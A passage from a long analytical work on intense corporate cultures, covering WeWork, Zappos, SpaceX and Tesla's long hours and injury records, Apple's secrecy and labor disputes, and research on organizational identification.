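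SoftBank rescued WeWork in October at a valuation of about $8 billion and offered Neumann a package worth up to about $1.7 billion. The next month WeWork laid off about 2,400 people, and many employees held options to buy shares for more than the shares were now worth. SoftBank later withdrew from part of the deal, and Neumann settled for less, but still received hundreds of millions of dollars. Enron's leaders had also fared far better than their staff when the company failed.

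WeWork went public in 2021 by merging with a listed shell company, and filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

### Culture, cheap capital and weak governance

The basic weakness of the business had little to do with culture. A company that rents offices on fifteen-year leases and lets them by the month is in trouble whenever demand falls. Regus, an older and much more conventional provider of serviced offices, put its American business into bankruptcy in 2003, after the dot-com crash. WeWork went bankrupt four years after Neumann left, when the pandemic had emptied offices and interest rates had risen. Neumann had signed many of the leases, but the bankruptcy is poor evidence about the effects of his charisma.

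Cheap capital explains how the losses became so large. Interest rates were low, and SoftBank had a fund of nearly $100 billion to invest in technology companies, several of which also lost billions without claiming a quasi-spiritual mission. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, reportedly toured WeWork's headquarters for about twelve minutes before deciding to invest, and encouraged Neumann to think bigger. Without that money, WeWork would have had to fill its buildings before opening more.

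Directors knew about some of Neumann's private dealings, but nobody inside the company stopped him because he could replace the board. The disclosures in the prospectus provided the check that the directors had not, because fund managers with no ties to WeWork could read them and decline to buy shares.

Neumann's charisma is partly responsible for both of these conditions, so the explanations can't be fully separated. Investors accepted his 20 votes a share because they believed he was exceptional. Fanelli and Misangyi extended the theory of charismatic leadership to people outside a company, such as shareholders and analysts, and Son is a good example. In November 2019 he said that his judgment had been poor and that he had overlooked Neumann's faults, especially on governance. But not every investor was persuaded. When SoftBank planned to invest about $16 billion in late 2018, backers of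 its fund balked, and the sum fell to $2 billion.

The internal culture therefore played a smaller role than popular accounts suggest. Because of it, employees probably worked more for less pay and were embarrassed to question investments like the wave pools. An office-rental company with the same leases, the same investors and a dull atmosphere would still have lost a lot of money, although it might have had more trouble attracting those investors.

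### Zappos

The online shoe retailer Zappos had a culture at least as intense. Tony Hsieh, its chief executive for about two decades, promoted ten core values, including "Create Fun and A Little Weirdness". He was willing to fire people who did their jobs well but were bad for the culture. Every year the company published a book of employees' descriptions of the culture, largely unedited.

Zappos offered new hires money to quit during their roughly four weeks of paid training. The offer started at $100 and grew to $2,000 and more. Only a few percent accepted.

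The offer makes leaving easier, whereas a cult makes it harder. Someone who privately thinks the culture is silly can leave early, with enough money to look for another job. Turning down $2,000 also gives people a reason to think they really want to work there, and is one of the small steps of commitment that O'Reilly described. Amazon, which bought Zappos in 2009 for about $1.2 billion, later made similar annual offers to its warehouse workers, so the method doesn't depend on fervor.

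Zappos also promised something that customers could check, and they shopped elsewhere if the shoes came late or the staff were rude. For most of his tenure, Hsieh worked under an owner that could replace him, whereas Neumann had the power to replace WeWork's board.

Hsieh's enthusiasm was harder to check when it concerned how the company was run. In 2013 Zappos began adopting holacracy, a system that replaces managers with self-organizing circles. In 2015 Hsieh told employees to embrace it or leave with severance pay, and about 14% left within weeks. The offer was generous to people who disagreed, but the company lost them when it most needed to hear what was wrong with the plan. Zappos later moved away from much of the system.

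Hsieh retired in August 2020 and died that November, aged 46, after a house fire. *Forbes* reported that the singer Jewel, a friend, had written to him that summer to warn that everyone around him was on his payroll. By then he had gathered a circle of paid companions in Utah, far from the retailer and its customers, and few of them had any reason to give him the same warning.

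## Greedy and total institutions: SpaceX and Tesla

Neumann and Hsieh tried to make work feel like a party. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, has mostly offered exhausting work toward very ambitious goals, and many employees have accepted. Critics sometimes compare such workplaces to barracks. Sociologists distinguish two kinds of organization that take over people's lives, greedy institutions and total institutions, and the distinction helps show where that comparison fails.

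### Goffman and Coser

The sociologist Erving Goffman spent a year in the mid-1950s observing a large mental hospital in Washington. In his resulting book, *Asylums* (1961), he defined a total institution as a place where many people in the same situation live and work, cut off from wider society for an appreciable time, in "an enclosed, formally administered round of life" (Goffman, in *Extracts from Erving Goffman*). Prisons are the clearest example, but members of a total institution need not have broken any law.

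Most people sleep, work and play in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. A landlord cannot fire a tenant, and a manager cannot evict an employee. According to Goffman, total institutions remove these barriers:

- Members do everything in the same place, under one authority.
- They do it in the company of many others, whom the staff treat alike.
- Officials set a tight daily schedule.
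- The schedule follows a single plan that serves the institution's official aims.

Goffman didn't expect every real institution to have all the features he described.

Lewis Coser, another American sociologist, outlined a different concept in *Greedy Organisations* (1967) and developed it in the book *Greedy institutions* (Coser, 1974). A greedy institution seeks its members' undivided loyalty and tries to weaken the claims that other people and groups have on them. His examples included Jesuits, Leninist parties and live-in servants. A party militant could live among ordinary neighbors because the party relied on his commitment and on a sharp distinction between insiders and outsiders. Sociologists have since applied the idea to competitive chess, which can take over a player's life even though it doesn't employ him.

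A technology company can be greedy by offering conveniences that keep employees working. Suppose it serves free dinner at seven, and an engineer who would have left at half past five works until then. The company gets ninety minutes of work for a $20 meal. A shuttle with internet access lets her work during her commute, and an on-site gym and laundry give her fewer reasons to leave. But the company doesn't decide when she sleeps or how she spends Saturday, and she can resign by email, so it isn't a total institution. It may not even be greedy if a parent who gets the laundry done at work can use the time saved to go home earlier without her manager minding.

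### A monastery, an oil rig and a campus with beds

Monks sleep, work and pray on one timetable under one abbot. Goffman counted monasteries as total institutions, although monks choose to enter and spend years on probation before taking final vows. An institution can therefore be total without holding anybody by force. A monastery also seeks a monk's whole loyalty, which is the main feature of Coser's greedy institutions, though these don't need walls.

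An offshore oil rig resembles a total institution while workers are on it. They eat, sleep and work twelve-hour shifts on the platform for two or three weeks, and usually can't leave without a helicopter. But the rig is hardly a greedy institution, because they then go home for about as long, and the oil company doesn't care whether they love drilling or spend their leave running a bar.

A campus with beds is harder to classify, because fire stations have beds too. It matters more whether employees have homes of their own and can go to them without losing standing at work. If the company also owns an employee's house and runs the town, the separate authorities that Goffman thought most people live under begin to merge.

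Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in South Texas, has moved in that direction. In May 2025 residents voted 212 to 6 to make it a city (Wall, 2026, *Worker dies at SpaceX's Starbase in leadup to Starship V3 megarocket launch*). Most of the voters had ties to SpaceX, and the first mayor was a company vice president. An employee who lives there and loses her job could also lose her home and most of her neighbors. But she can still drive to Brownsville for the evening, and nobody schedules her day off. Starbase is a company town, a kind of community that has existed for more than a century.

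### Michel's bankers

People in greedy institutions often insist that they chose their hours. Alexandra Michel, a former Goldman Sachs associate turned academic, studied how bankers at two Wall Street banks came to believe this. *The Limits of Socialization* (Michel, 2010) describes the project as a nine-year qualitative study of the body's part in organizational control. She watched bankers at work and interviewed them repeatedly as their careers progressed. *Why bankers overwork, even when they leave banking* (eFinancialCareers, 2020) says that she followed 24 entry-level bankers for six years, rather than the nine years in the title of her main article.

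According to the abstract in Social Science Space's *As Featured Today in the Wall Street Journal's Health Section* (2012), the banks' controls, including the way they socialized newcomers, targeted bankers' bodies. The banks officially promoted autonomy and work-life balance, but they also provided round-the-clock administrative help, meals, cars home and other services that removed the ordinary reasons to stop working. A banker who could get a document typed at three in the morning had no practical reason to wait until nine, and his colleagues weren't waiting either. No manager had to tell him to stay, so staying late seemed to be his own decision. Kunda's engineers at Digital reasoned similarly.

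For about three years this worked well for the banks. The bankers worked 80 hours a week or more and treated their bodies as tools that should obey them. From the fourth year, bankers developed insomnia, palpitations, addictions and lasting illnesses, and many responded by trying even harder to control themselves. Their creativity and judgment suffered. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that every banker Michel observed had developed a stress-related ailment within several years.

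From about the sixth year, some of the bankers began to treat exhaustion as information. They slept more and set limits, and Michel found that they became harder for the bank to control but better at work that required judgment. Most did not change this way. For *Dualism at Work*, Michel followed bankers for thirteen years, including at the organizations they joined after leaving the banks. She told eFinancialCareers that she was still studying them. Most were still overworking.

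The banks may have taught people a habit of overwork that outlasted the job, or they may have hired people who would have overworked anywhere. Michel's study can't settle this because it had no comparison group of similar graduates who took calmer jobs. The timing of the breakdowns suggests that the hours did harm, but some people in their thirties fall ill in any profession. The study does show that feeling free to choose one's hours is weak evidence of controlling them, since the bankers felt that they were choosing even while the banks arranged their surroundings to keep them working.

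### SpaceX's mission and results

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to make humanity "multiplanetary", meaning able to live beyond Earth, including on Mars. The journalist Ashlee Vance wrote in a 2015 biography that Musk interviewed almost all of the first thousand employees, including janitors, and that candidates wrote him an essay about why they wanted to work there. This fits Collins and Porras's idea of selection for tight fit.

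A November 2023 Reuters investigation, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of Reuters*, described long hours at SpaceX, based on public records and interviews with more than three dozen people. Four current or former employees said that some workers at Starbase, which Reuters called the Brownsville site, slept there so they could work more than 80 hours a week. Others described welders who worked up to twelve hours a day, six days a week, in tents where the temperature often passed 100 degrees Fahrenheit, and who got intravenous fluids when the heat overcame them and then went back to work.

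SpaceX's first three rockets failed, and the fourth reached orbit in 2008. The company landed a booster in 2015, flew one again in 2017, and in 2020 became the first private company to put people in orbit. By 2024 it was launching more than 130 times a year. Some engineers told Reuters that they enjoyed the lack of bureaucracy, and Chris Cunnington, a former engineer at the Texas test site, thought the company balanced speed and safety well.

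Rockets also give quick and public results, so SpaceX's engineers couldn't have gone on for years believing in a design that didn't work. But a successful launch doesn't show whether the welders had respirators.

### The 2022 letter

In June 2022, a group of SpaceX employees circulated an open letter that called Musk's public behavior "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment." It urged executives to distance the company from his posts and enforce its policy against harassment, and hundreds of employees eventually signed. A few weeks earlier, *Business Insider* had reported that SpaceX settled with a flight attendant who accused Musk of sexual misconduct. Musk denied the accusation.

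The next day, SpaceX fired four of the employees who wrote the letter. Its human-resources staff then investigated others, and the company fired four more after they admitted taking part, according to *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers' harassment case into arbitration* (Santiago, 2026). Reuters counted nine dismissals in all.

IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports that Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told staff the letter had made employees "feel uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied". Her objection to the method was reasonable, since a mass appeal for signatures during the working day puts pressure on people who would rather stay out of it. But in another email, which Reuters saw, she told staff to focus on the mission of getting humanity to Mars as quickly as possible. Tom Moline, one of the fired engineers, said she told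 him that SpaceX was firing him for distracting workers from that mission.

The employees who wrote the letter objected to the chief executive's conduct and to uneven enforcement of the company's rules. Shotwell answered by invoking the mission, which they had not questioned. The battery chemist would be in the same position if her managers took a complaint about a fire in the test lab as a lack of interest in batteries. One case can't establish how SpaceX treats criticism generally, and a former executive told Reuters that Musk listened to people willing to argue with him face to face about safety. But most welders never meet Musk, and arguing with him in a meeting is different from writing a letter that hundreds of colleagues can sign.

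Eight of the engineers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that protects most private-sector workers who act together to improve their conditions. The board's officials issued a complaint against SpaceX in January 2024. SpaceX sued the board, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, and won injunctions that a federal appeals court upheld in August 2025. The company also argued that it fell under the jurisdiction of the National Mediation Board, which oversees railroads and airlines.

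The labor board's general counsel under President Biden had rejected that argument. President Trump fired her in January 2025, and that April her successor's office asked the Mediation Board for its view. The engineers pointed out that SpaceX, unlike an airline, carries only "hand-picked customers". In January 2026 the Mediation Board sided with SpaceX because "space transport includes air travel" and because anyone can email the company to ask about buying a trip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026). National Law Review's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026) records that the labor board dismissed the case on February 9. It never decided whether the firings were legal. SpaceX workers now come under a law with no equivalent protection for this kind of collective complaint.

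In their own lawsuit, filed in California in 2024, the engineers allege retaliation, harassment and discrimination, and say that Musk personally ordered the firings. SpaceX has denied the allegations (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). On November 10, 2026, an appeals court ruled two to one that the engineers could pursue their case in court despite having signed arbitration agreements. No court has yet ruled on the claims themselves.

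### Injuries at SpaceX

Reuters documented at least 600 injuries to SpaceX workers since 2014. They included nine head injuries, 17 crushed hands or fingers, more than 170 strains and sprains, and eight accidents that led to amputations. One worker, Lonnie LeBlanc, died in 2014 after he sat on a load of foam insulation to hold it down because the crew had no straps. The true total is certainly higher, because most SpaceX sites failed for years to file the annual reports that federal rules require.

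Reuters could calculate 2022 rates for four sites and compare them with the average for companies that make missiles and space vehicles.

| SpaceX site | Injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, 2022 | Compared with the industry average of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Brownsville, Texas | 4.8 | 6 times |
| McGregor, Texas | 2.7 | 3.4 times |
| Hawthorne, California | 1.8 | 2.3 times |
| Redmond, Washington | 0.8 | Equal |

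The comparison is a little unfair to Brownsville, where SpaceX was putting up buildings and testing rockets as well as manufacturing them, but Brownsville's rate was still twice that of American construction companies, which was about 2.4 that year. Because the rates are based on hours worked, they understate the yearly risk to people who work very long hours. At 4.8 injuries per 100 full-time workers, someone working 40 hours a week has roughly a 5% chance of injury each year, and someone working 80 hours has nearly a 10% chance, even if fatigue makes no difference.

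Reuters described an accident at SpaceX in Hawthorne in January 2022, when part of an engine flew off during a pressure test and fractured the skull of Francisco Cabada, a technician. He was still in a coma nearly two years later. According to former employees, managers had rejected a new training program because it would cause delays, and had told engineers to test fewer individual parts because Musk wanted faster progress. Two of them said the company had already found a flaw in the part that struck Cabada, but the redesigned version wasn't ready.

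SpaceX did not respond to Reuters. In written answers to California's workplace-safety regulator, it said that it trained staff extensively, had amply tested the part and could not reasonably have foreseen the failure. It placed responsibility on "responsible engineers", employees accountable for every aspect of a component. Three employees said the company had fired one such engineer and a manager. But two others said these engineers had little control over the testing teams. A former executive said that SpaceX's leaders knew the company's injury rates were high and attributed them to a young workforce in a dangerous industry.

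Regulators had fined the company a total of $50,836 for the death and seven serious accidents. NASA had paid it $11.8 billion.

The Texas Observer's *Worker's Death at SpaceX Factory Follows Hundreds of Injuries* reports that SpaceX recorded 427 injuries to its own employees at Starbase between January 2022 and June 2025, and that the site's 2025 injury rate was more than five times the industry average. On May 15, 2026, Jose Luis Bautista, a 25-year-old contractor, died there when an unsecured beam he had attached himself to fell about 50 feet. Federal inspectors opened an investigation. Less than a month later, SpaceX raised $75 billion in its initial public offering.

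### Tesla's production push

Long hours and rigid deadlines are hallmarks of both SpaceX and Tesla, according to Fortune (2024). The best-known example is Tesla's effort to build the Model 3, its first mass-market car. Musk had promised 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla fell far short. In 2018 it put up a huge tent beside its factory in Fremont, California, and ran an assembly line inside. Musk slept at the factory, and staff worked long shifts and weekends. In the last week of June, Tesla made just over 5,000 Model 3s.

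Musk later said the company had been within "single-digit weeks" of death. If so, the push may have saved tens of thousands of jobs, and people who worked through those weekends had good reason to be proud. But Musk had caused part of the emergency himself by trying to automate too much of the production line. In April 2018 he publicly called this his mistake and added that "humans are underrated".

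Tesla's demands also outlasted the emergency. Musk had sent staff an email headed "Ultra hardcore" in 2012, when Tesla was preparing to build its Model S. In November 2018, after Tesla had met its Model 3 target, he wrote on Twitter that nobody changed the world on 40 hours a week, and suggested about 80. In 2022 he told Tesla's office staff to spend at least 40 hours a week on site or leave. That year he also bought Twitter and gave its employees about a day to commit to being "extremely hardcore" or take three months' severance. In 2024 he used the term to demand job cuts rather than harder work, telling Tesla managers to be "absolutely hard core" about reducing staff.

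Tesla's injury record at its Fremont factory is disputed. Worksafe, a Californian nonprofit, calculated that the factory had 8.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2015, compared with an average of 6.7 for carmakers. Tesla said it had brought the rate down to the industry average by 2017. In April 2018 the news organization Reveal reported that Tesla had left some injuries out of its records by classing them as personal medical matters. Tesla denied this and accused Reveal of working with union supporters, who were trying to organize the factory at the time. Fremont's 2015 rate was about 30% above the industry average, a far smaller gap than at SpaceX's Brownsville site, but both companies' figures depend on how accurately they record injuries.

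### Volunteers, pay and difficult goals

Defenders of this way of working usually argue that employees consent to it. Nobody has to work for Musk, his reputation is no secret, and an engineer who can get a job at SpaceX can get one almost anywhere. This argument is strong for many engineers, but weaker for people whose circumstances change after they join, as the health of Michel's bankers did, and for those who can't easily leave. A foreign worker on an H-1B visa, which ties a skilled worker to a sponsoring employer, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or another way to stay in the United States. Tesla employs many such workers. SpaceX employs far fewer, because export rules restrict foreigners' access to rocket technology, so the visa objection applies less there.

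The next premise is that the companies pay well. This depends on the hours, since a salary of $150,000 comes to $75 an hour for a 40-hour week and half that for an 80-hour one. Much of the pay has been stock, which employees receive in stages. If an engineer is granted $500,000 in shares that vest evenly over five years and leaves after two, she gives up $300,000, or $900,000 if the share price has tripled. A defender can say that she loses only pay she hasn't yet earned, and that she knew the terms. But she also risks losing those shares if she signs a letter that might get her fired. Before SpaceX went public, TechCrunch reported that the company could bar people from its periodic share sales for breaking company policies, so even shares she already owned might have been hard to sell.

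The third premise is that lesser effort would not have reached these goals. SpaceX has outpaced its competitors, including Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, but it also made better bets on reusable rockets and won large government contracts early. Research on working hours also gives some reason to doubt the premise. The economist John Pencavel analyzed records of British munitions workers in the First World War and found that those who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. Engine design is a different kind of work, but tired engineers probably make more mistakes, and mistakes in rockets are expensive.

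Even if the goals required long hours, they didn't require all the risks that workers faced. Giving welders respirators and putting a protective box around an engine under test would have delayed SpaceX by some days or weeks. In 2016 Musk hoped to send the first people to Mars in 2024. The company missed that date by years anyway, so the time saved by skipping such precautions probably didn't matter much.

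None of the three premises covers people who never agreed to the risks, such as SpaceX's customer service staff in Redmond. SpaceX put two small laboratories that worked with lead next to their department. The staff wore no protective equipment and filed dozens of internal complaints about symptoms, but management did not act until the state began to investigate, according to Truthout's *SpaceX Lab Workers Allegedly Dried Metal Part in Employee Breakroom Toaster Oven*. SpaceX is contesting the state's findings and a $6,000 fine.

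SpaceX's risk-taking also endangered airline passengers. In early 2025 two of its Starship rockets exploded within three months over busy airspace, although the Federal Aviation Administration had predicted "minor or minimal" disruption. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that one diverted plane carrying 283 passengers ran low on fuel, and its pilot declared an emergency and flew through a designated debris zone to reach an airport. SpaceX could say that regulators had approved the flights, which makes the government partly responsible, but the passengers had not volunteered for the risk.

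## Secrecy and divided knowledge: Apple

Many companies hide their plans from competitors, but Apple also hides them from most of its own staff. It has hired engineers who found out what they would be building only after they started work. The journalist Adam Lashinsky, who wrote a book about Apple, called the company "cultish" on the inside.

Organizational secrecy is the deliberate concealment of information by members of an organization, from outsiders or from each other. Compartmentalization is dividing information among employees so that each knows only what her task requires. *Secrecy at Work*, by the management scholars Costas and Grey, distinguishes formal secrecy, which rests on law and regulation, from informal secrecy, which rests on networks and trust. It also describes public secrecy, in which people know something but don't discuss it, as when a whole department knows that its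 director drinks too much.

On their account, secrecy creates a social order as well as protecting information. A secret separates the people who know it from those who don't. Those who know it gain status because someone trusted them, and they have a bond that excludes everyone else. The book's table of contents compares formal secrecy to walls and corridors, which keep some people out and lead others to one another. It adds that formal secrecy does not follow clear principles or arise from functional need alone. Restricting access to information is therefore poor evidence that the information needs protecting.

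### Who knows what at Apple

Apple employees learn of a new project when carpenters appear, according to *This is how Apple keeps the secrets* (Lashinsky, 2012). New walls go up, frosted windows replace clear ones, and some badges stop opening doors they used to open. People outside the project don't ask about it.

Before discussing a secret in a meeting, Apple employees have to make sure everyone in the room is "disclosed", the company's word for being cleared to know it. Some people can enter areas that their own boss can't. The company has an internal directory but no organization charts. Some teams have competed against each other without knowing it. Jon Rubinstein, then a senior hardware executive, said in 2000 that Apple had "cells, like a terrorist organization".

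Of Apple's 140,000 employees, 5,000 had clearance for its self-driving car project and only 1,200 were "core" employees, who could enter the project's building, according to a criminal complaint described by Lashinsky (2019). The building did not list the project. The complaint accused one of the core employees of stealing secrets.

Secrecy begins with recruitment. Some people accept "dummy positions" and learn what the job really is after joining. Scott Forstall, who ran the first iPhone's software, testified in 2012 that he couldn't tell candidates inside Apple what the project was, only that they would give up nights and weekends for years. *Wired* reported that hardware engineers tested the phone with fake software while programmers worked on circuit boards in wooden boxes, and that only about 30 senior people had seen the whole phone when Apple announced it.

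At a security briefing on their first day, employees also learn that they will be fired for revealing a secret, even by accident. Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, warned staff before company-wide broadcasts that he would fire and prosecute leakers, and one former employee had nightmares about it. According to company lore, plainclothes security agents listened for loose talk at a bar near the headquarters. Lashinsky doesn't know whether this was true and thinks it didn't matter, since employees repeated the story. According to a 2018 internal memo that was leaked to Bloomberg, Apple had caught 29 leakers the year before, and 12 of them were arrested.

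Some of this closely resembles practices that critics associate with cults. One former executive signed agreements not to discuss a project even with his wife and children. Coser thought greedy institutions make this kind of claim on outside loyalties. But doctors and tax inspectors also keep secrets from their families, and few people think they belong to a cult. The status that secrecy creates is more distinctive. Apple had an unwritten caste system in which the industrial designers were at the top, and few colleagues ever entered their laboratory. One engineer said his colleagues' work at Apple was "their true religion". Most of Lashinsky's sources had left the company, and many were anonymous, but their accounts of the procedures agree closely.

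### What secrecy achieves

The woman who led one security briefing explained that press coverage of a surprise launch was worth millions of dollars. Secrecy also protects sales of existing products, since customers who know a better phone is coming will wait for it. Apple said expectations of a new iPhone hurt sales of the iPhone 4 in 2011. Secrecy also gives competitors less time to respond.

These reasons don't justify secrecy in every case. Apple announced the first iPhone almost six months before it went on sale, when there was no older iPhone whose sales the announcement could hurt.

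Hiding projects from colleagues makes leaks less likely because fewer people can cause one. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 people, 70% with 1,200 and more than 99% with 5,000. At that rate, clearing thousands of people for the car project made a leak almost certain. Dividing the knowledge still limited what each person could reveal, since someone who has seen only the brakes can't say much about the rest of the car.

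Lashinsky adds that people who can't interfere in each other's work have more time for their own, and that it is hard to play office politics without information. This is plausible, but people can also work better when they know what their work is for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that technicians doing calculations for the atomic bomb at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing their purpose. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They became enthusiastic and invented better methods, which would have been hard to do without understanding the problem.

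### What people with fragments can't check

An engineer who knows only the battery can tell whether it works, but not whether it will overheat the camera beside it. A phone built by ten teams has 45 pairs of teams whose parts might clash. If the teams are arranged in a ring and each knows about the parts of its two neighbors, the engineers can spot clashes in ten of those pairs. The few people at the top who see everything, who are also the busiest, have to catch the clashes in the other 35.

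Something similar may have happened with the iPhone 4 in 2010. Its metal rim was also its antenna, and a hand covering a gap in the rim could weaken the signal. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Apple had given phone networks test phones disguised so that testers couldn't touch the outer surface, which made the fault hard to discover. But the *Journal* reported that Apple's engineers knew of the risk and that Jobs liked the design, so secrecy was probably not the main cause. Apple said the phone dropped less than one additional call per hundred compared with the previous model, and it gave customers free cases.

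Feynman described a far more dangerous case at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers were purifying uranium without knowing it was for a bomb. They handled it in solution and stored it in quantities that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required, but not that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water. Physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but nobody at the plant knew enough to ask them.

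### Jobs and the reality distortion field

Compartmentalization makes a company depend more on the judgment of the few people who see the whole, and at Apple that meant Jobs above all. In February 1981 the programmer Andy Hertzfeld joined the small team designing the Macintosh. Its software manager, Bud Tribble, showed him a schedule that had the computer shipping in about ten months, which Hertzfeld thought was crazy. In Gizmodo's retelling, Tribble explained that Jobs insisted on shipping in early 1982 and would not accept answers to the contrary, because he had a "reality distortion field", a term Tribble said he had taken from *Star Trek*. The Computer History Museum's *Bud Tribble* also credits him with coining the term to describe Jobs.

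Hertzfeld, who published his recollections about two decades later, used the term for a mixture of persuasive talk, willpower and readiness to bend any inconvenient fact. If one argument failed, Jobs switched to another. Sometimes he adopted his opponent's position and acted as though he had always held it. The effect worked even on people who knew about it, just as Digital's official culture worked on the engineers who joked about it. Cult of Mac, drawing on Hertzfeld's stories, reports that Jobs talked people out of quitting. Burrell Smith, who designed the Macintosh's circuitry, decided that the only way to resign was to urinate on Jobs's desk, because Jobs would have no answer to that.

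The Macintosh shipped in January 1984, two years late. Jobs's certainty had not made the schedule realistic, but it did help at the end. About a week before the factory needed the software, the programmers concluded that they couldn't finish it in time and asked to ship a provisional version first. Jobs refused and told them to get back to work. They hardly slept that week and finished on the morning of the deadline.

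The year before, the same certainty had nearly left the computer without a disk drive. Apple's own drive was unreliable, and the engineers wanted to use a new one from Sony. Jobs decided another Japanese company, Alps, could produce a cheaper version in time, and ordered his staff to stop dealing with Sony. Two of them, Bob Belleville and George Crow, thought Alps would be late and secretly kept working with Sony. When Jobs turned up unexpectedly, they hid a visiting Sony engineer in a janitor's closet. Alps then admitted it needed another 18 months, and the Sony drive saved the launch.

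Jobs overruled an estimate of how much software work his own team could do in a week, and his confidence could increase that amount by making people try harder. It had no effect on how long Alps needed. His engineers could correct the mistake because the team was small and they understood the project well enough to know that a late drive would delay the computer. They also reversed Apple's usual secrecy by hiding information from the boss. These are fond stories about a product that became famous, and teams that worked just as hard under similar pressure and failed have left fewer memoirs.

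### Pay and working conditions

Most private-sector employees in the United States have a legal right to discuss pay and working conditions. Lashinsky reported in 2012 that Apple discouraged employees from talking about money. In September 2021 someone leaked details of an internal meeting where managers had answered questions about pay equity and a Texas anti-abortion law. Tim Cook, then chief executive, wrote to all staff that "people who leak confidential information do not belong" at Apple, according to Engadget's *US labor board drops allegation that Apple's CEO violated employees' rights* (2025). He said Apple did not tolerate leaks about products or confidential meetings.

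Ashley Gjøvik, a senior engineering manager whom Apple fired that month, filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board. According to Insurance Journal (2024), she said Apple's rules deterred employees from discussing matters such as pay equity and sex discrimination with each other and the press. Apple accused her of disclosing confidential product information. The board's officials issued a complaint about the rules in September 2024, and Apple settled in April 2025. It agreed not to enforce its old definition of proprietary information anywhere in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal* (2025). Under the notice to employees that the board approved, Apple may not define confidential information as "anything not explicitly, publicly, or purposefully disclosed by Apple". The new definition excludes wages, hours and working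 conditions.

A second case, about Apple's treatment of particular employees, went better for the company. In September 2025 the board withdrew its claims that Cook's email was unlawful and that Apple had illegally fired Gjøvik and Janneke Parrish, a leader of the #AppleToo protest movement. Charges by Cher Scarlett, another former employee, about the suppression of pay discussions were still open, although Engadget had first reported that the board had dropped them too. The NLRB's *Order Severing Cases, Amended Complaint and Notice of Hearing* left part of Gjøvik's case open, and that part settled in August 2026. Before then, she had filed a new charge accusing Apple of breaking the 2025 agreement. The settlements and withdrawals do not establish whether Apple broke the law.

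Amar Bhakta, an Apple employee, sued the company in California in December 2024, accusing it of monitoring and censoring him. His lawyers also allege that Apple can take back earned shares from employees who disclose any confidential information (Outten & Golden, *Apple Faces Labor Lawsuit in California Over Employee Speech Restrictions*). Apple disagreed with the claims and said it trains all employees every year on their right to discuss wages, hours and working conditions (Fortune, 2024).

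The legal standard may soon favor employers. Crystal Carey, listed in the NLRB's *Apple Inc* docket as one of Apple's lawyers in the settled case, has since become the board's general counsel. She wants to reverse precedents on work rules, according to National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for August 2026* (2026). The 2025 withdrawals came before she took office.

### Protecting a product or protecting managers

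The labor board judges a confidentiality rule largely by how employees would understand it. In March 2026 its lawyers approved a policy that treated anything an employee learned at work as confidential, which sounds at least as broad as Apple's old rule. Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins* reports their reasoning that the policy's examples, such as financial and customer information, showed it didn't cover working conditions. A company can therefore comply with the law and still withhold a great deal from its employees about how it is run.

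It may help to ask what harm would follow if every employee learned the secret but nobody outside did. With an unreleased phone, the harm is that 140,000 people are much more likely to leak it than 1,200. With salaries, the main harm is that managers would have to explain why one engineer earns less than another. A competitor could also use salary figures to poach staff, but it can already ask the people it interviews what they earn.

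Cook's leaked meeting is harder to classify. Employees had already heard what managers said about pay equity, so secrecy could only keep it from the public. Managers may speak more frankly when they expect their words to stay private, which benefits employees too. But secrecy prevented employees from using public opinion to press for changes, and Apple's competitors had little to gain from managers' answers.

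Product secrets usually end at launch, when anyone can buy the product. Apple's old definition of a secret covered everything the company had not chosen to disclose, so some information might have stayed secret forever. Managers also decide what is secret, which lets them hide their own mistakes. Theranos, a blood-testing company, restricted what its teams could share with each other to hide that its product didn't work. Confidentiality and exit agreements at some AI labs have raised similar suspicions.

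A flaw in an unreleased product is both a legitimate secret and an embarrassing one. Before the launch, Apple would have had good reason to keep the iPhone 4's antenna problem from Samsung, but no good reason to stop an engineer from reporting it to someone who could delay the phone, even if that person wasn't cleared to know about the antenna.

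## Overidentification and wrongdoing on the company's behalf

Secrecy rules can stop an engineer from reporting a flaw, but even without them she may keep quiet because she thinks of the company as "we" and doesn't want to see it harmed. Organizational identification is the degree to which people define themselves by their membership in an organization. Since about 2010, researchers have studied whether it leads employees to do wrong for their employer's benefit.

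### Identification, commitment and liking the boss

The idea entered management research largely through *Social identity theory and the organization*, a 1989 article in which Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael described identification as a perception of oneness with a group. They argued that people identify more readily with a group when it is distinctive and prestigious and when they are aware of outsiders. On the usual questionnaire, strongly identified employees agree that they say "we" rather than "they" about the company, and that criticism of it feels like a personal insult.

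An employee can be satisfied without identifying with the company, if she likes her work and regards the company as the place where she does it. She can also be committed to the company, out of gratitude or because she wants to stay, while seeing it as separate from herself. Loyalty to a leader can conflict with identification, as when a team follows its boss to a competitor. The battery chemist might identify with the cause of cheaper batteries and hardly at all with the company.

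These distinctions are clearer in theory than in questionnaires. Michael Riketta's 2005 meta-analysis of 96 samples found a correlation of 0.78 between identification and emotional commitment. In *Back to the Future*, which revisits the 1989 article after 35 years, Ashforth and Mael say they would now give more space to feelings and to internalization, the adoption of a group's values as one's own.

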